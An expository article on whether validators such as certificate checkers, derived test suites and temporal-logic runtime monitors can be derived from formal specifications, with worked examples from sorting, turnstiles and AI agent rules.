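# Can the Validator of an AI System Be Derived from Its Specification?

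## What it would mean to derive a validator

A specification defines which behaviours of a system are acceptable. A formal specification is written in a language with a mathematical meaning, so every behaviour either satisfies it or does not. A validator is any procedure that checks a system, or one of its actions, against a specification and accepts or rejects it. Examples include test suites, proof checkers, programs that monitor a running system, and graders that score an AI model's answers during training.

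In most engineering work, people write the specification, which says what the software should do, separately from the validator, such as a set of tests. Often the same person writes both, but only care and skill connect them. The alternative is to derive the validator from the specification by a method with a theorem about the result. The question of when this is possible belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science that deals with mathematical specification and proof. The question matters for AI because nobody writes a trained model's behaviour line by line, so confidence in the model has to come largely from checking it.

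### A checker for sorting

Sorting a list of numbers is a small example. The specification is that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Suppose a programmer writes a checker that confirms that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. For the input [3,1,2], this checker correctly accepts [1,2,3] but wrongly accepts [1,1,1] too. If the programmer adds a test that the output has the right length and that each of its numbers occurs in the input, [1,1,1] still passes.

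A validator is sound if it accepts only what satisfies the specification, so the programmer's checker is unsound, even after the repair. A validator is complete if it accepts everything that satisfies the specification. Ordinary tests are often incomplete. In a Brown University programming assignment, students sort people by age, and the specification leaves open the order of people of the same age. A test that compares the output with one fixed list can therefore reject a correct program.

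*Program Correctness through Self-Certification* (Namjoshi and Zuck, 2025) treats a specification as a set of acceptable pairs (x, y) of input and output. Its validator V takes x, y and a witness w, which is extra evidence that the program supplies with its output. V is sound if V(x, y, w) is true only for acceptable pairs, whatever w is, and complete if every acceptable pair has some w that makes V true. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a V that is always false is sound, but such a V is useless because it rejects every output.

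The specification of sorting defines which input-output pairs to accept, but not how to recognise them. Checking the order takes one pass through the list. Namjoshi and Zuck note that checking whether the output has the same items as the input is essentially as hard as sorting. A checker could sort the input itself and compare the results, but it would then contain a second sorting program, which could have its own bugs.

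They avoid this by using a certificate, which is evidence that comes with a result and that a small checker can examine without redoing the work. The sorting program records, for each place in the output, which place in the input the item came from. For input [3,1,2] and output [1,2,3], the record is [2,3,1]. The validator confirms that every entry is a real position, that no position occurs twice (it marks each one in a table), and that the items match. This takes time proportional to the length of the list. If the output were [1,1,1], the record would have to be [2,2,2], which the validator would reject at the second 2.

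UC Davis' *Lecture 11* describes a check that needs no certificate. It forms the polynomial P(x) = (x − a₁)(x − a₂)…(x − a_N) from the input a₁, …, a_N, forms Q(x) from the output in the same way, and compares their values at random points from a large set. The polynomials are identical if the input and output contain the same items, and otherwise agree at only a few points. For [3,1,2] and [1,1,1], those points are x = 1 and x = 5/3, so a whole number drawn at random from a large range will almost always expose the error. Together with the test for order, this check gives a validator that is complete, and sound with high probability.

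So one specification allows several validators, which need different amounts of resources and give different guarantees, and somebody had to think of each. Namjoshi and Zuck list as an open question whether there is a systematic way to find a certification scheme for any specification. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) shows that every deterministic program can produce certificates of a weak kind without becoming substantially slower. But the construction helps only where somebody has already done the hard part, which is formally proving the program correct. The paper calls the construction artificial and describes finding good certificates as an art form. For validators in general, a proof related to test suites shows that no single method works for every specification.

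### The specification is one input of three

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the usual scheme of formal verification. A verifier takes a model of the system, S, a model of its environment, E, and the property to verify, Φ. It answers yes if S satisfies Φ in E, and no otherwise. A no typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that violates Φ. Some tools also provide a proof when the answer is yes.

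Of the three inputs, only Φ is the specification. The other two are easy to overlook in sorting, because S is a short program and E is only the assumption that the program may receive any list of numbers. In Seshia and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, Φ is the requirement that the car keep a minimum distance from every object while moving, which they consider straightforward to write down. S includes a neural network trained on millions of data points. E is rush-hour traffic, and they doubt that anyone can even list all the variables needed to model it.

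For device drivers and similar systems, engineers usually use an environment model that permits more behaviour than can really occur. If the system is safe in that model, it is also safe in reality. Seshia and colleagues say this approach is likely to fail for driving, because the verifier would report too many impossible violations for its results to be useful. Somebody has to build a more accurate model of traffic, and Φ provides very little of the information needed to do so.

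Whether a validator needs S and E depends on whether it judges one run or all runs. The certificate checker for sorting judges one run at a time and never inspects the program, which is why, as Namjoshi and Zuck stress, a single validator works for every sorting algorithm. But it guarantees nothing about the next run. That is tolerable for sorting, since the user can throw a bad list away, but a car collision can't be undone. For cars, people therefore want an answer about all runs in advance, which requires S and E as well as Φ.

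The word "validator" can also mislead, because engineers use "validation" to mean checking whether the specification is the right one. They call checking whether the system meets its specification "verification". Course slides from UC Irvine, which take their definitions from a 1984 article by Boehm, summarize verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" Here a validator is any machinery that judges the system, so nearly all of its work is verification in the engineers' sense. Compiler researchers use the word in the same way. Deriving a validator doesn't help answer the engineers' validation question. If whoever writes the sorting specification forgets the clause about the same items, a correctly derived validator will accept [1,1,1]. The specification gap is the difference between what the formal specification requires and what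 people wanted, and it is widest where people start from ordinary language.

### Four ways to get a validator

A derivation is a method that produces a validator from a specification, with a theorem linking the validator's verdicts to the specification's meaning. In practice, people get validators in four ways: a fixed compiler translates the specification, someone deduces it through a proof about that particular specification, a search proposes a candidate that an independent checker examines, or a person or language model writes it directly.

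Translation is the clearest case. *Computing Correctly with Inductive Relations* (Paraskevopoulou, Eline and Lampropoulos, 2022) presents a translator for Coq, a program for writing formal proofs and checking them by machine. Coq users often write specifications as rules. For example, three rules define when a list is in order: the empty list is in order, a list with one item is in order, and a list that begins with x and y is in order if x ≤ y and the list from y on is in order. The translator turns such rules into a checker, with a piece of code for each rule. Each piece tests whether the input has the shape its rule describes, then checks the rule's conditions, calling the whole checker again where a condition repeats the property. The checker accepts the input if any rule succeeds.

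Proof scripts then construct a proof that each checker is sound and complete, and Coq checks that proof. Paraskevopoulou and colleagues tried the method on the specifications in two volumes of an online textbook series, *Software Foundations*, and it handled 30 of 38 in one volume and 67 of 71 in the other. The method derives checkers in the full sense, but the three rules for "in order" cover only half of the sorting specification. The derived checker correctly accepts [1,1,1], because that list is in order.

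Deduction also counts as derivation. A type system is a set of rules by which a compiler rejects programs that might go wrong when they run. Designers usually invent the rules by hand and then try to prove that no program that passes them can go wrong. *Sound-By-Construction Type Systems*, by Bahr, Garby and Hutton, starts from that theorem and uses the standard proof techniques in reverse to derive the rules. The method is not automated, so a person has to go through the argument again for each new language.

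With search, the theorem is about the checker, so nobody has to trust whatever did the searching. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes how this works for neural networks that control machines. A learner trains the controller together with a second function, the certificate. A verifier tests whether the certificate meets its formal conditions, and any counterexample it finds goes into the training data for another round. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) uses the term "certifiable machine learning" for AI systems that deliver results with certificates of this general kind.

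Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that an unverified compiler followed by a validator gives the same guarantee as a verified compiler, provided the validator has a proof of soundness. The validator compares the source program with the compiled one. If it accepts, the system releases the compiled program, and otherwise it reports an error. *Formal verification of translation validators* presents two such validators with machine-checked proofs. This approach can take much less work than verifying the compiler. Namjoshi and Zuck report that one team needed about 10,000 lines of proof and more than a person-year to verify a 1,000-line step in a compiler. For a step of the same kind and size, making the code produce certificates took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks.

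Search counts as derivation only if the independent checker tests the candidate against the specification itself. If the checker only runs the candidate on more examples, it proves no theorem, and the search does not count. The search may also find nothing, which would leave the question open.

Writing a validator does not by itself count as deriving it, however good the writer is. Namjoshi and Zuck wrote their sorting validator themselves and then verified it in the proof assistant Ivy, which gave it the theorem that a derivation needs. A validator written by a language model is likewise only a proposal until somebody proves it sound against the specification.

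### What a derivation has to establish

A derived validator's verdicts must preserve the meaning of the specification, in rejections as well as acceptances, and the procedure must finish with an acceptable amount of computation. These two requirements are in tension. The checkers of Paraskevopoulou and colleagues can return three answers: yes, no, and "not within this many steps". The third is needed for specifications such as the pair of rules that 0 is zero and that n is zero if n + 1 is zero. Only the number 0 satisfies these rules, but a checker given 5 will try 6, then 7, and so on until it reaches its step limit, however high the user sets it. It then returns the third answer, which is correct but doesn't settle whether 5 satisfies the rules.

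Verifiers for neural networks face the same tradeoff. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) distinguishes complete tools, such as Reluplex and Marabou, from tools such as AI2 and DeepPoly, which are sound but incomplete and so may fail to confirm that a safe network is safe. A soundness theorem doesn't determine how much incompleteness people can tolerate. Leroy notes that a compiler that reports an error for every program meets the definition of "verified", and leaves it to ordinary testing to show that a compiler succeeds on the programs people care about.

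A derivation must also declare what it adds to the specification, which is the environment model and the trusted base. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the validator's verdict to be reliable: the checker, the software that runs it, and any mathematics it relies on. Namjoshi and Zuck doubt that a fully trustworthy base exists, since theorem provers have bugs too, and they suggest running the same certificate through several of them. Another option is to make the base smaller. *Incremental Certificate Learning* lets the solver use rounded arithmetic because a small program then checks its certificates in exact fractions and rejects any that rounding has made invalid.

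Finally, the validator has to check the same object that people deploy. Analysis tools for safety-critical software usually examine the source code, but the aircraft runs the compiled code. Rival points out in *LCERTIFY translation validator* that if the compiler is wrong, the analysis of the source is no longer sound for the running program. For this reason, the avionics standard DO-178B recommends examining the compiled code. Even Leroy's verified compiler relied on an unverified parser, assembler and linker. A system that keeps learning after release is no longer the one that was checked as soon as it changes, so Seshia and colleagues conclude that verification must either cover future changes or run again as they happen.

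## Test suites derived from axioms and state machines

A test suite, the most familiar kind of validator, checks a finite number of runs, while most specifications cover infinitely many. A method that derives tests from a specification therefore needs a theorem that justifies using the results of the tested runs to draw conclusions about the rest. Every such theorem relies on an assumption about the program under test. Computer scientists have proved such theorems for specifications written as axioms and for those written as state machines.

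### Testing against axioms

An algebraic specification describes a data type by equations that its operations must satisfy, and leaves open how the operations work. The running example of Gaudel and Le Gall (2008), in *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications*, is a container of numbers, which behaves much like a list. The empty container is [], and y :: c is the container c with the number y added. One operation, isin(x, c), tells whether x is in c. Another, remove(x, c), takes out one copy of x. Each has three axioms, and those for remove are:

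- remove(x, []) = []
- if x = y, then remove(x, y :: c) = c
- if x ≠ y, then remove(x, y :: c) = y :: remove(x, c)

A test is an axiom with a concrete value in place of every variable, called a ground instance. Substituting 0 for x and y and [0] for c in the second axiom gives remove(0, [0, 0]) = [0]. The tester runs the program on both sides and compares the results. The exhaustive test set contains every ground instance of every axiom, so deriving it takes only substitution. Instances whose condition is false always pass, so the tester can drop them.

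The exhaustive test set is infinite, and even a program that passed all of it might be wrong unless it also met what Gaudel and Le Gall call testability hypotheses. The program must be deterministic, since otherwise it could pass each test once and fail the same test later. The specified operations must be able to build every value the program can hold, or it may hold values that no test mentions. The tester also needs a reliable way to compare results. Their theorem is that, under these hypotheses, a program passes the exhaustive set if and only if it satisfies the axioms, which is the result a derivation requires. They add that all testing methods rely on assumptions about the program, openly or not, because a "diabolic" program could behave well until the tests are over.

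To get a finite set, the tester makes further assumptions. A uniformity hypothesis is the assumption that the program behaves the same way across a group of tests, so one test can stand for the group. A regularity hypothesis is the assumption that a program that passes every test up to a certain size also passes all larger ones. With one uniformity hypothesis per axiom, the infinite set for containers shrinks to six tests. The three tests for `remove` could be `remove(1, []) = []`, `remove(0, [0, 1]) = [1]` and `remove(1, [0]) = 0 :: remove(1, [])`.

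An incorrect program can easily pass those six tests. Suppose a programmer misreads the specification and writes a remove function that deletes every copy of x. It passes all six but fails remove(0, [0, 0]) = [0] from the exhaustive set, so the uniformity hypothesis is false for this program.

Gaudel and Le Gall's remedy is unfolding, which splits a group by replacing an operation with its own axioms. The right-hand side of the third axiom contains remove(x, c), and c can be empty, begin with x, or begin with another number. If it begins with x, the axiom becomes remove(x, y :: x :: c′) = y :: c′. They write that this leads to a test that remove takes out only one of several copies, but it does so only if the tester picks a c′ that contains another x. The faulty program still passes remove(1, [0, 1]) = [0] and fails remove(1, [0, 1, 1]) = [0, 1]. LOFT, a tool by their colleague Marre, works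 out the cases automatically and then generates an arbitrary test for each, so whether it finds this bug depends on which test it generates.

Unfolding can continue indefinitely, but in Gaudel and Le Gall's experience, one or two levels give what test engineers consider good coverage. They are more wary of assuming regularity. A program that stores its container in an array of 100 places can pass every test with up to 100 numbers and fail at 101, so they advise checking the code for such limits before choosing a size. Bernot (1992) notes in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications* that the size of the test set depends on the strength of the hypotheses. The axioms determine the infinite set of tests, but people decide how much to assume to reduce it, and they cannot tell from the axioms whether those assumptions hold for a particular program.

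### Chow's method for state machines

For specifications written as finite state machines, a single number can replace all those hypotheses. A finite state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and its current state and the input determine its output and next state. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) uses a turnstile as an example. It has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin (c) and a push on the bar (p). In the locked state, a coin unlocks the turnstile without any visible response, and a push gives the output "locked". In the unlocked state, a coin changes nothing, and a push gives the output "free", lets the person through and locks the turnstile again.

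Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, gave a recipe for testing such machines, which Vasilevskii had found independently and which now goes by the name of the W-method. Let the specification have n states and let X be its set of inputs. The tester needs three ingredients:

1. A set P of input sequences that exercises every transition. For each state and each input, P contains a sequence that reaches the state and the same sequence followed by the input. For the turnstile, P is the empty sequence, c, p, cc and cp.
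2. A set W of input sequences that tells any two states apart by their outputs. For the turnstile, W contains only p, since a push gives "locked" in one state and "free" in the other.
3. A number m, at least as large as n, which bounds the number of states of the implementation.

In the notation of lecture slides by Peleska (2008), the suite is P · (W ∪ X·W ∪ … ∪ Xᵐ⁻ⁿ·W). Each test is a sequence from P, then up to m − n arbitrary inputs, then a sequence from W. The theorem is that if an implementation with at most m states gives the specified outputs on this suite, it does so on every input sequence. The theorem requires a deterministic specification that defines a response to every input in every state, with no unreachable states and no two states that behave identically. The implementation must accept the same inputs as the specification and start each test from the same state.

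If m = 2, the turnstile's suite consists of five tests: p, pp, cp, ccp and cpp. Suppose a faulty turnstile locks again after a second coin. The tests p, cp and cc cover every transition, but the faulty turnstile passes all three because the second coin produces no visible response either way. The W-method's test ccp adds a push after the two coins. The correct response to that push is "free", but the faulty turnstile responds "locked". Chow calls this fault a transfer error, meaning a transition that gives the right output but leads to the wrong state, and shows that the usual practice of covering every branch can miss it.

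Chow proves this by counting the states that the tests distinguish. W distinguishes at least n states in any implementation that passes. It may fail to separate others, but Chow shows that as long as different states remain unseparated, allowing one more input before W separates at least one more group. After m − n extra inputs, the tests distinguish all the different states of the implementation. Since P contains sequences that end just before and just after every transition, the tests then match each transition of the implementation with one in the specification, so the two machines produce the same outputs for every input sequence.

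The number of tests depends on m, the bound on the program's number of states. For the turnstile, the suite has 3·2ᵐ⁻¹ − 1 tests, which is 11 for m = 3 and 6,291,455 for m = 22. A test that is the beginning of another needs no separate run, so the suite takes 3 runs for m = 2, 6 for m = 3 and 3,145,728 for m = 22. A bound of 22 is not excessive. Vaandrager and Melse observe that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states, so four extra variables could turn the turnstile's 2 states into 32, and the suite for m = 32 has more than six billion tests.

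If the implementation has more than m states, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the tests will expose a fault. For example, a turnstile that lets a person through free on the fifth push in a row needs six states, four of them to count pushes. The 11 tests for m = 3 have at most four inputs each, so this turnstile passes them all. The 95 tests for m = 6 are certain to expose it. Vaandrager and Melse give the general argument that no finite suite is complete without some assumption about the implementation, because an implementation can follow the specification for as many inputs as the longest test has and then do something else.

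Chow acknowledged that choosing m takes human judgment. He also used the method in reverse, deriving the tests from a design that might be wrong, letting m be a guess at the size of the correct design, and having a person compare the responses with informal requirements. He tried this with pencil and paper on three systems, assuming m = n each time. A graphics command language with 7 states and 18 inputs needed about 400 tests, which revealed eight errors. A module of a process control system needed 48, which revealed a subtle error that simpler coverage rules could have missed. The third system, for telephone switching, needed 135 tests after simplification, and he checked only a few of them.

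The method is infeasible for a large neural network. Nobody designed the network's internal states, so the only defensible bound on how many there are is the number of configurations its memory allows. A network that carries just 100 bits from one input to the next can have 2¹⁰⁰ states, and even with two possible inputs, the number of tests would have more than 10²⁹ digits. A language model carries forward the whole text so far and has tens of thousands of possible inputs at each step.

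Researchers have tried to replace m with a more realistic assumption. Vaandrager and Melse assume that every state of the implementation lies within k inputs of a state that the specification's own access sequences reach. They prove that the W-method's existing tests also cover this much larger class. The turnstile's 11 tests catch every fault in an implementation of up to five states, provided that each state is within one input of a state reached by doing nothing or inserting a coin. The suite still grows exponentially in k, and tests for a small k miss faults that appear only after a long, specific series of inputs, like the five pushes. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends the W-method to machines that may respond to the same inputs in several ways and to machines whose transitions carry numerical weights. Its completeness theorem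 also holds only if the implementation belongs to a class that the tester has to assume.

### Why no method works for every program

Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out a method that needs no such assumption and works for every program. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. Satisfying a given specification is usually a property of this kind.

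In *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* (1976), Howden calls a set of test data reliable for a program if it reveals an error whenever the program is incorrect. He proved that no testing strategy that an algorithm can carry out is reliable for all programs.

No algorithm can produce a reliable finite test set for every program, even when the specification is just "always output 0". For any computation M, we can write a program that on input k runs M for k steps, then outputs 1 if M has finished and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, and it is correct exactly if M never finishes. If an algorithm could produce a reliable finite test set for it, we could run those tests to learn whether M ever finishes. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed no algorithm can do. A reliable test set still exists for every program, because a single input on which it fails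 is enough if the program is wrong, and any set will do if it is right.

In *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Zhu, Hall and May restate the result for coverage rules such as "execute every statement". Such a rule would be ideal if all test sets that satisfy it led to the same verdict and if, for every error, at least one of those sets revealed it. No computable rule has both properties for all programs. The paper describes how research then moved from ideal criteria to usable approximations.

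In 1982, Budd and Angluin distinguished reliable test sets from adequate ones. Bergadano and Gunetti restate the distinction in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*. A test set is reliable with respect to a correct program if the program under test must agree with the correct program on all inputs whenever it agrees on the tests. A test set is adequate with respect to a set of alternative programs if it is reliable with respect to each of them, so that it distinguishes the program under test from every alternative that behaves differently. If the alternatives include a correct program, an adequate test set is also reliable.

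Generating adequate tests automatically is closely related to deciding whether two programs are equivalent, meaning that they give the same output on every input. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) proves that an automatic method for generating such tests would make equivalence between the program and any of its alternatives decidable, since one could generate the tests, run both programs on them and see whether they agree. Bergadano and Gunetti prove a converse, that adequate tests can be generated if the set of alternatives is finite and equivalence is decidable. Their procedure looks for an alternative that agrees with the program on the tests so far but is not equivalent to it, then adds an input on which the two differ. It repeats this until every alternative that passes the tests is equivalent to the program.

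The solution is to restrict the class of programs, and some restrictions work very well. Budd and colleagues consider decision tables, which list rules of the form "if these conditions hold, take these actions". A table with 20 yes-or-no conditions has about a million possible inputs. If it has 10 rules, at most 400 tests are needed to distinguish it from every other table with the same conditions and actions, under certain assumptions, including that no two rules have the same set of actions. They also consider programs that only take lists apart and join the pieces, with no branches, loops or wasted steps. There are infinitely many of these programs, but one test is enough to distinguish any of them from all the others, because if all the items in the input are different, the output shows where each piece came from.

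The W-method assumes that the machine under test has at most m states and a given set of inputs and outputs. Ignoring the names of the states, there are finitely many such machines, and an algorithm can decide whether two of them are equivalent. Howden's result concerns all programs, so it doesn't apply here.

It doesn't apply to most trained neural networks either. An image classifier always finishes, and it has finitely many inputs, so in principle one could try them all. But there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, which is far too many to test. Restricting the class of programs helps less than it might seem. According to *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976), finitely many tests settle whether two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite set, and the expected number of tests is at most the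 logarithm of the size of the set. All networks of one architecture form a finite set, since computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits. For a billion 16-bit weights, the base-2 logarithm is 16 billion, which is large but not absurd.

But the result compares two programs in the set, so one of them would have to be a network already known to be correct, and anyone who had such a network would deploy it. Some cases can also need far more tests than the expected number. For example, if each wrong candidate differs from the correct one on only one input, and that input is different for each candidate, ruling them all out takes a separate test for each.

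### Accepting a failure rate

Another response is to relax the specification. People can require that the system fail on less than a fraction ε of the inputs it receives, rather than never fail, and accept a probability δ that the validator passes a system that fails more often. A short calculation then gives the number of tests needed.

If the system's true failure rate is at least ε, one randomly drawn input passes with probability at most 1 − ε, and n independent inputs all pass with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep this bound at or below δ, n must be at least ln δ / ln(1 − ε). With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this gives 2,995 samples, all of which have to pass. The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of states, the number of weights or the programming language.

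Reducing ε increases the number of tests required far more than reducing δ does. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the number to 6,905, while reducing ε to one in a million raises it to about three million. A system that answers a million questions a day and fails on slightly fewer than one in a thousand meets the specification with almost a thousand failures a day.

The calculation bounds how often a bad system passes. People often misread it as a 95% probability that a system that passes is good, but if nearly all candidates are bad, most of those that pass may be bad too. The validator also rejects many good systems. One with a true failure rate of 0.0005, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. In the terms used for sorting, this validator is sound with high probability but far from complete.

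Using ε and δ this way also assumes that the samples are independent and come from the distribution of inputs the system will meet in use. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, apply ε and δ to the related problem of how many random tests it takes before further tests stop reaching new parts of the code. They tried their bound on 7,198 units of Java code and on an autonomous driver in a simulator. They also assume independent samples, and note that conclusions about reliability after deployment depend on an accurate "operational profile", the distribution of inputs in real use.

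The independence assumption is easy to violate. Suppose somebody generates 3,000 test questions from 30 randomly chosen templates, and the system answers either all or none of each template's questions correctly. The effective number of samples is then 30, and 30 passes support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 9.5%. The calculation also fails if developers retrain a model until it passes a fixed set of 2,995 inputs, because they have then selected the model for passing those inputs.

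The deployment distribution is a bigger problem, because nobody can derive it from the specification. It is an environment model, the input that Seshia and colleagues call E, and people have to estimate it from past use or guess it. Users change their habits once a system is available. An attacker who finds one input that makes the system fail can send it a million times, so a fault too rare to appear in any reasonable sample becomes the usual case. For example, the five-push turnstile is safe enough while people mostly insert coins, but becomes useless once the fault is widely known.

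### Recognising a right answer

Everything so far assumes that somebody can tell whether a test's output is correct. Testers call whatever decides this an oracle, and the difficulty of getting one is called the oracle problem. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker described a program as "non-testable" if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the right answer takes too much effort to do in practice. Many programs exist because people don't know the answer. Weyuker discussed writing a second program independently and comparing their outputs, which helps only to the extent that the programmers make different mistakes.

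The problem remains even with axioms. The test remove(3, []) = [] requires comparing two containers, and a program may offer no way to compare them directly. In that case, Gaudel and Le Gall observe the containers through operations that return numbers or truth values, and check, for example, that isin(3, remove(3, [])) equals isin(3, []). There are infinitely many such observations, since the tester may first add or remove any series of numbers. In general, none of them can be safely left out, because for each one there could be a faulty program that only that observation exposes. So the tester also has to choose which observations to make.

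The oracle problem is acute in machine learning. Nobody can write a program that decides whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, which is why people train networks to do it, and labelling photographs by hand is slow. A common response is metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998. The tester looks for a relation that must hold between the outputs for related inputs, and checks it without knowing what either output should be. For instance, the sine of x must equal the sine of π − x. For a driving system, the tester might add light rain to a picture of a road and check that the steering angle stays about the same.

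Some tests derived from axioms already work this way. The axioms for isin imply that isin(1, [0, 3]) = isin(1, [3]), and a tester can run both sides without knowing whether 1 is in either container. This relation follows from the specification, so a violation proves that the program is wrong. The rain relation rests on somebody's judgment rather than on a formal specification, and it fails in a heavy enough downpour, when the car should behave differently. Relations of this kind also give unsound validators. A network that always steers straight ahead passes the rain test on every picture, and it would pass any other test that checks only whether the answer stays the same.

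Where a formal specification is possible, a more direct reply is to write it so that it can serve as the oracle. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, call a specification executable as a test oracle if a computer can use it to decide whether a given behaviour is allowed. Such a specification can be a set of assertions in ordinary code, a program that reads a record of what the system did, or sometimes a reference implementation. A tester can then generate inputs automatically without writing down the expected result of each. A disagreement between the code and the specification may reveal a mistake in the specification instead of the code, and Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod count this as a benefit.

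Their argument concerns ordinary engineering, where specifications are mostly prose, which nobody can run a test against. They cite the GCC compiler, where one part treats the origin of a pointer value as significant and another treats pointers as plain integers, so the two parts apply conflicting rules about which optimisations are legal. They expect AI to make matters worse if it produces more code by the same cycle of testing and debugging. Developers can already write partial executable specifications in the programming language they use, and go on to proof where testing isn't enough. Precise specifications of the layers underneath, such as C or a processor architecture, take much more work, and each one so far has taken a substantial group of researchers many years.

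An executable specification solves the oracle problem of deciding whether an output is correct, but it doesn't determine which tests to run. The tester still needs a bound, a hypothesis or a distribution to choose them. Each verdict must also be based on a finite record. This works for sorting and turnstiles, but no finite record can violate a requirement such as "every request eventually gets an answer", because the answer might still come.

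## Runtime monitors derived from temporal logic

A monitor is a validator that watches a running system and checks its behaviour so far. It needs no specially chosen test inputs, because ordinary use supplies them, and no estimate of how many states the system has. Like the certificate checker for sorting, it checks one run at a time and guarantees nothing about the others. A monitor can be derived fully automatically from a specification in temporal logic, with a theorem that covers both acceptances and rejections. The monitor works from a record in which somebody has already translated the system's behaviour into the symbols of the specification. For AI agents, producing that record is often harder than deriving and running the monitor.

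### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, describes a run as an infinite sequence of steps. At each step, every basic proposition, such as "delete" or "backup", is either true or false. Formulas combine propositions with "and", "or" and "not" (written ¬), and with operators about time:

- X p: p holds at the next step.
- F p: p holds now or at some later step.
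- G p: p holds now and at every later step.
- p U q ("p until q"): q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that.

The rule "no deletion before a backup" then becomes (¬delete) U backup. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) works through a rule of the same form, in which a C++ program must not start a thread before it has finished initialising.

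A monitor observes only a finite beginning of the run, called a trace, so Bauer and colleagues use three verdicts: "true" if every infinite continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

### From the formula to the monitor

The construction has six steps:

1. Take the formula and its negation.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton. This is a finite state machine for infinite traces, which accepts a trace if it can read it while passing through certain marked states infinitely often.
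3. For each state, check whether the automaton would accept any infinite trace at all if it started there. This is the emptiness check.
4. Turn both automata into machines for finite traces, which accept a trace if it can lead to a state that passed the check. The first machine now accepts exactly the traces that can still go on to satisfy the formula, and the second those that can still go on to violate it.
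5. Make both machines deterministic, so that each trace leads to a single state.
6. Run them side by side. If the first rejects, the verdict is "false". If the second rejects, it is "true". If both accept, it is "inconclusive". Finally, merge states that behave alike.

The theorem is that the monitor's output equals the three-valued verdict for every finite trace. The monitor therefore reports a violation as soon as one becomes unavoidable.

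For the backup rule, both automata wait while neither event occurs. The first moves to a "done" state on a backup and has no move for a deletion without a backup. The second moves to a "broken" state on a deletion without a backup and has no move for a backup. All four states pass the emptiness check. The table shows both automata on two traces, where "stuck" means that an automaton has no move left and therefore rejects.

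| Event | Automaton for the rule | Automaton for its negation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First trace:* list files | waiting | waiting | inconclusive |
| back up | done | stuck | true |
| delete | done | stuck | true |
| *Second trace:* list files | waiting | waiting | inconclusive |
| delete | stuck | broken | false |
| back up | stuck | broken | false |

The finished monitor has three states, one for each verdict. A step that contains both a backup and a deletion satisfies the rule, because U restricts only the steps before the backup. The formula is slightly stronger than the English rule, since it requires a backup to happen eventually. Dropping that requirement gives the same monitor, because the two versions differ only on an infinite run with no backup and no deletion.

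The emptiness check matters when duties conflict. Suppose an agent must eventually delete a customer's record, and must never delete anything after a legal hold. If the hold comes before the deletion, the agent can no longer satisfy both duties. A monitor for the combined formula reports the violation at the hold, while separate monitors for the two duties would still be inconclusive.

The main drawback is the monitor's size. Steps 2 and 5 can each increase it exponentially, and some formulas require a monitor of doubly exponential size. Bauer and colleagues' software avoids building the whole machine by tracking the set of states that the trace so far could have reached. *LTL3 Tools* is a public implementation of the construction.

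### Which rules a monitor can settle

Some formulas never get a verdict. One example is G(request → F answer), which means "every request is eventually answered". A finite trace, like a finite test record, can't violate this formula, since the answer may still come, and can't confirm it, since a later request may never be answered. The verdict is therefore inconclusive after every finite trace, so the derived monitor has a single state and is useless.

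By contrast, a monitor for "every request is answered within three steps" can return "false". If a request comes at step 5 and is still unanswered after step 8, the verdict is "false" at step 8, because no continuation can repair the violation. The monitor can never return "true", because the next request may always go unanswered. It can confirm only that a particular request was answered in time.

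Bauer and colleagues call a formula monitorable if every finite trace has some continuation that leads to a definite verdict. A monitorable formula can still have violations that a monitor never detects. One example is the rule that an agent must idle or work until it files a report, or else idle forever. As long as the agent has only idled or worked, a report would satisfy the rule and a step with no idling, work or report would violate it, so the rule is monitorable. But an agent that works forever and never reports also violates the rule, and no finite trace is enough to show this.

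*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of monitorability, under which a monitor must detect every violation or every satisfaction. For a version of LTL whose operators can carry time limits, the paper gives a test that needs only the text of the formula. One rewrites the formula using only "and", ¬ and U (F p becomes "true U p"), then counts the negations around each U that has no time limit. A monitor can detect every violation if all these counts are odd, and every satisfaction if they are all even.

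"Every request is eventually answered" becomes ¬(true U (request and ¬(true U answer))). The outer U is inside one negation and the inner U is inside two, so the formula passes neither test. With a deadline on the answer, the inner U no longer counts, and a monitor can detect every violation. The test also separates the two versions of the backup rule. The U in (¬delete) U backup is inside no negation, so a monitor can miss violations in which nobody ever makes a backup. The looser version, ¬(¬backup U (delete and ¬backup)), passes the test for violations, so it is better for a safeguard.

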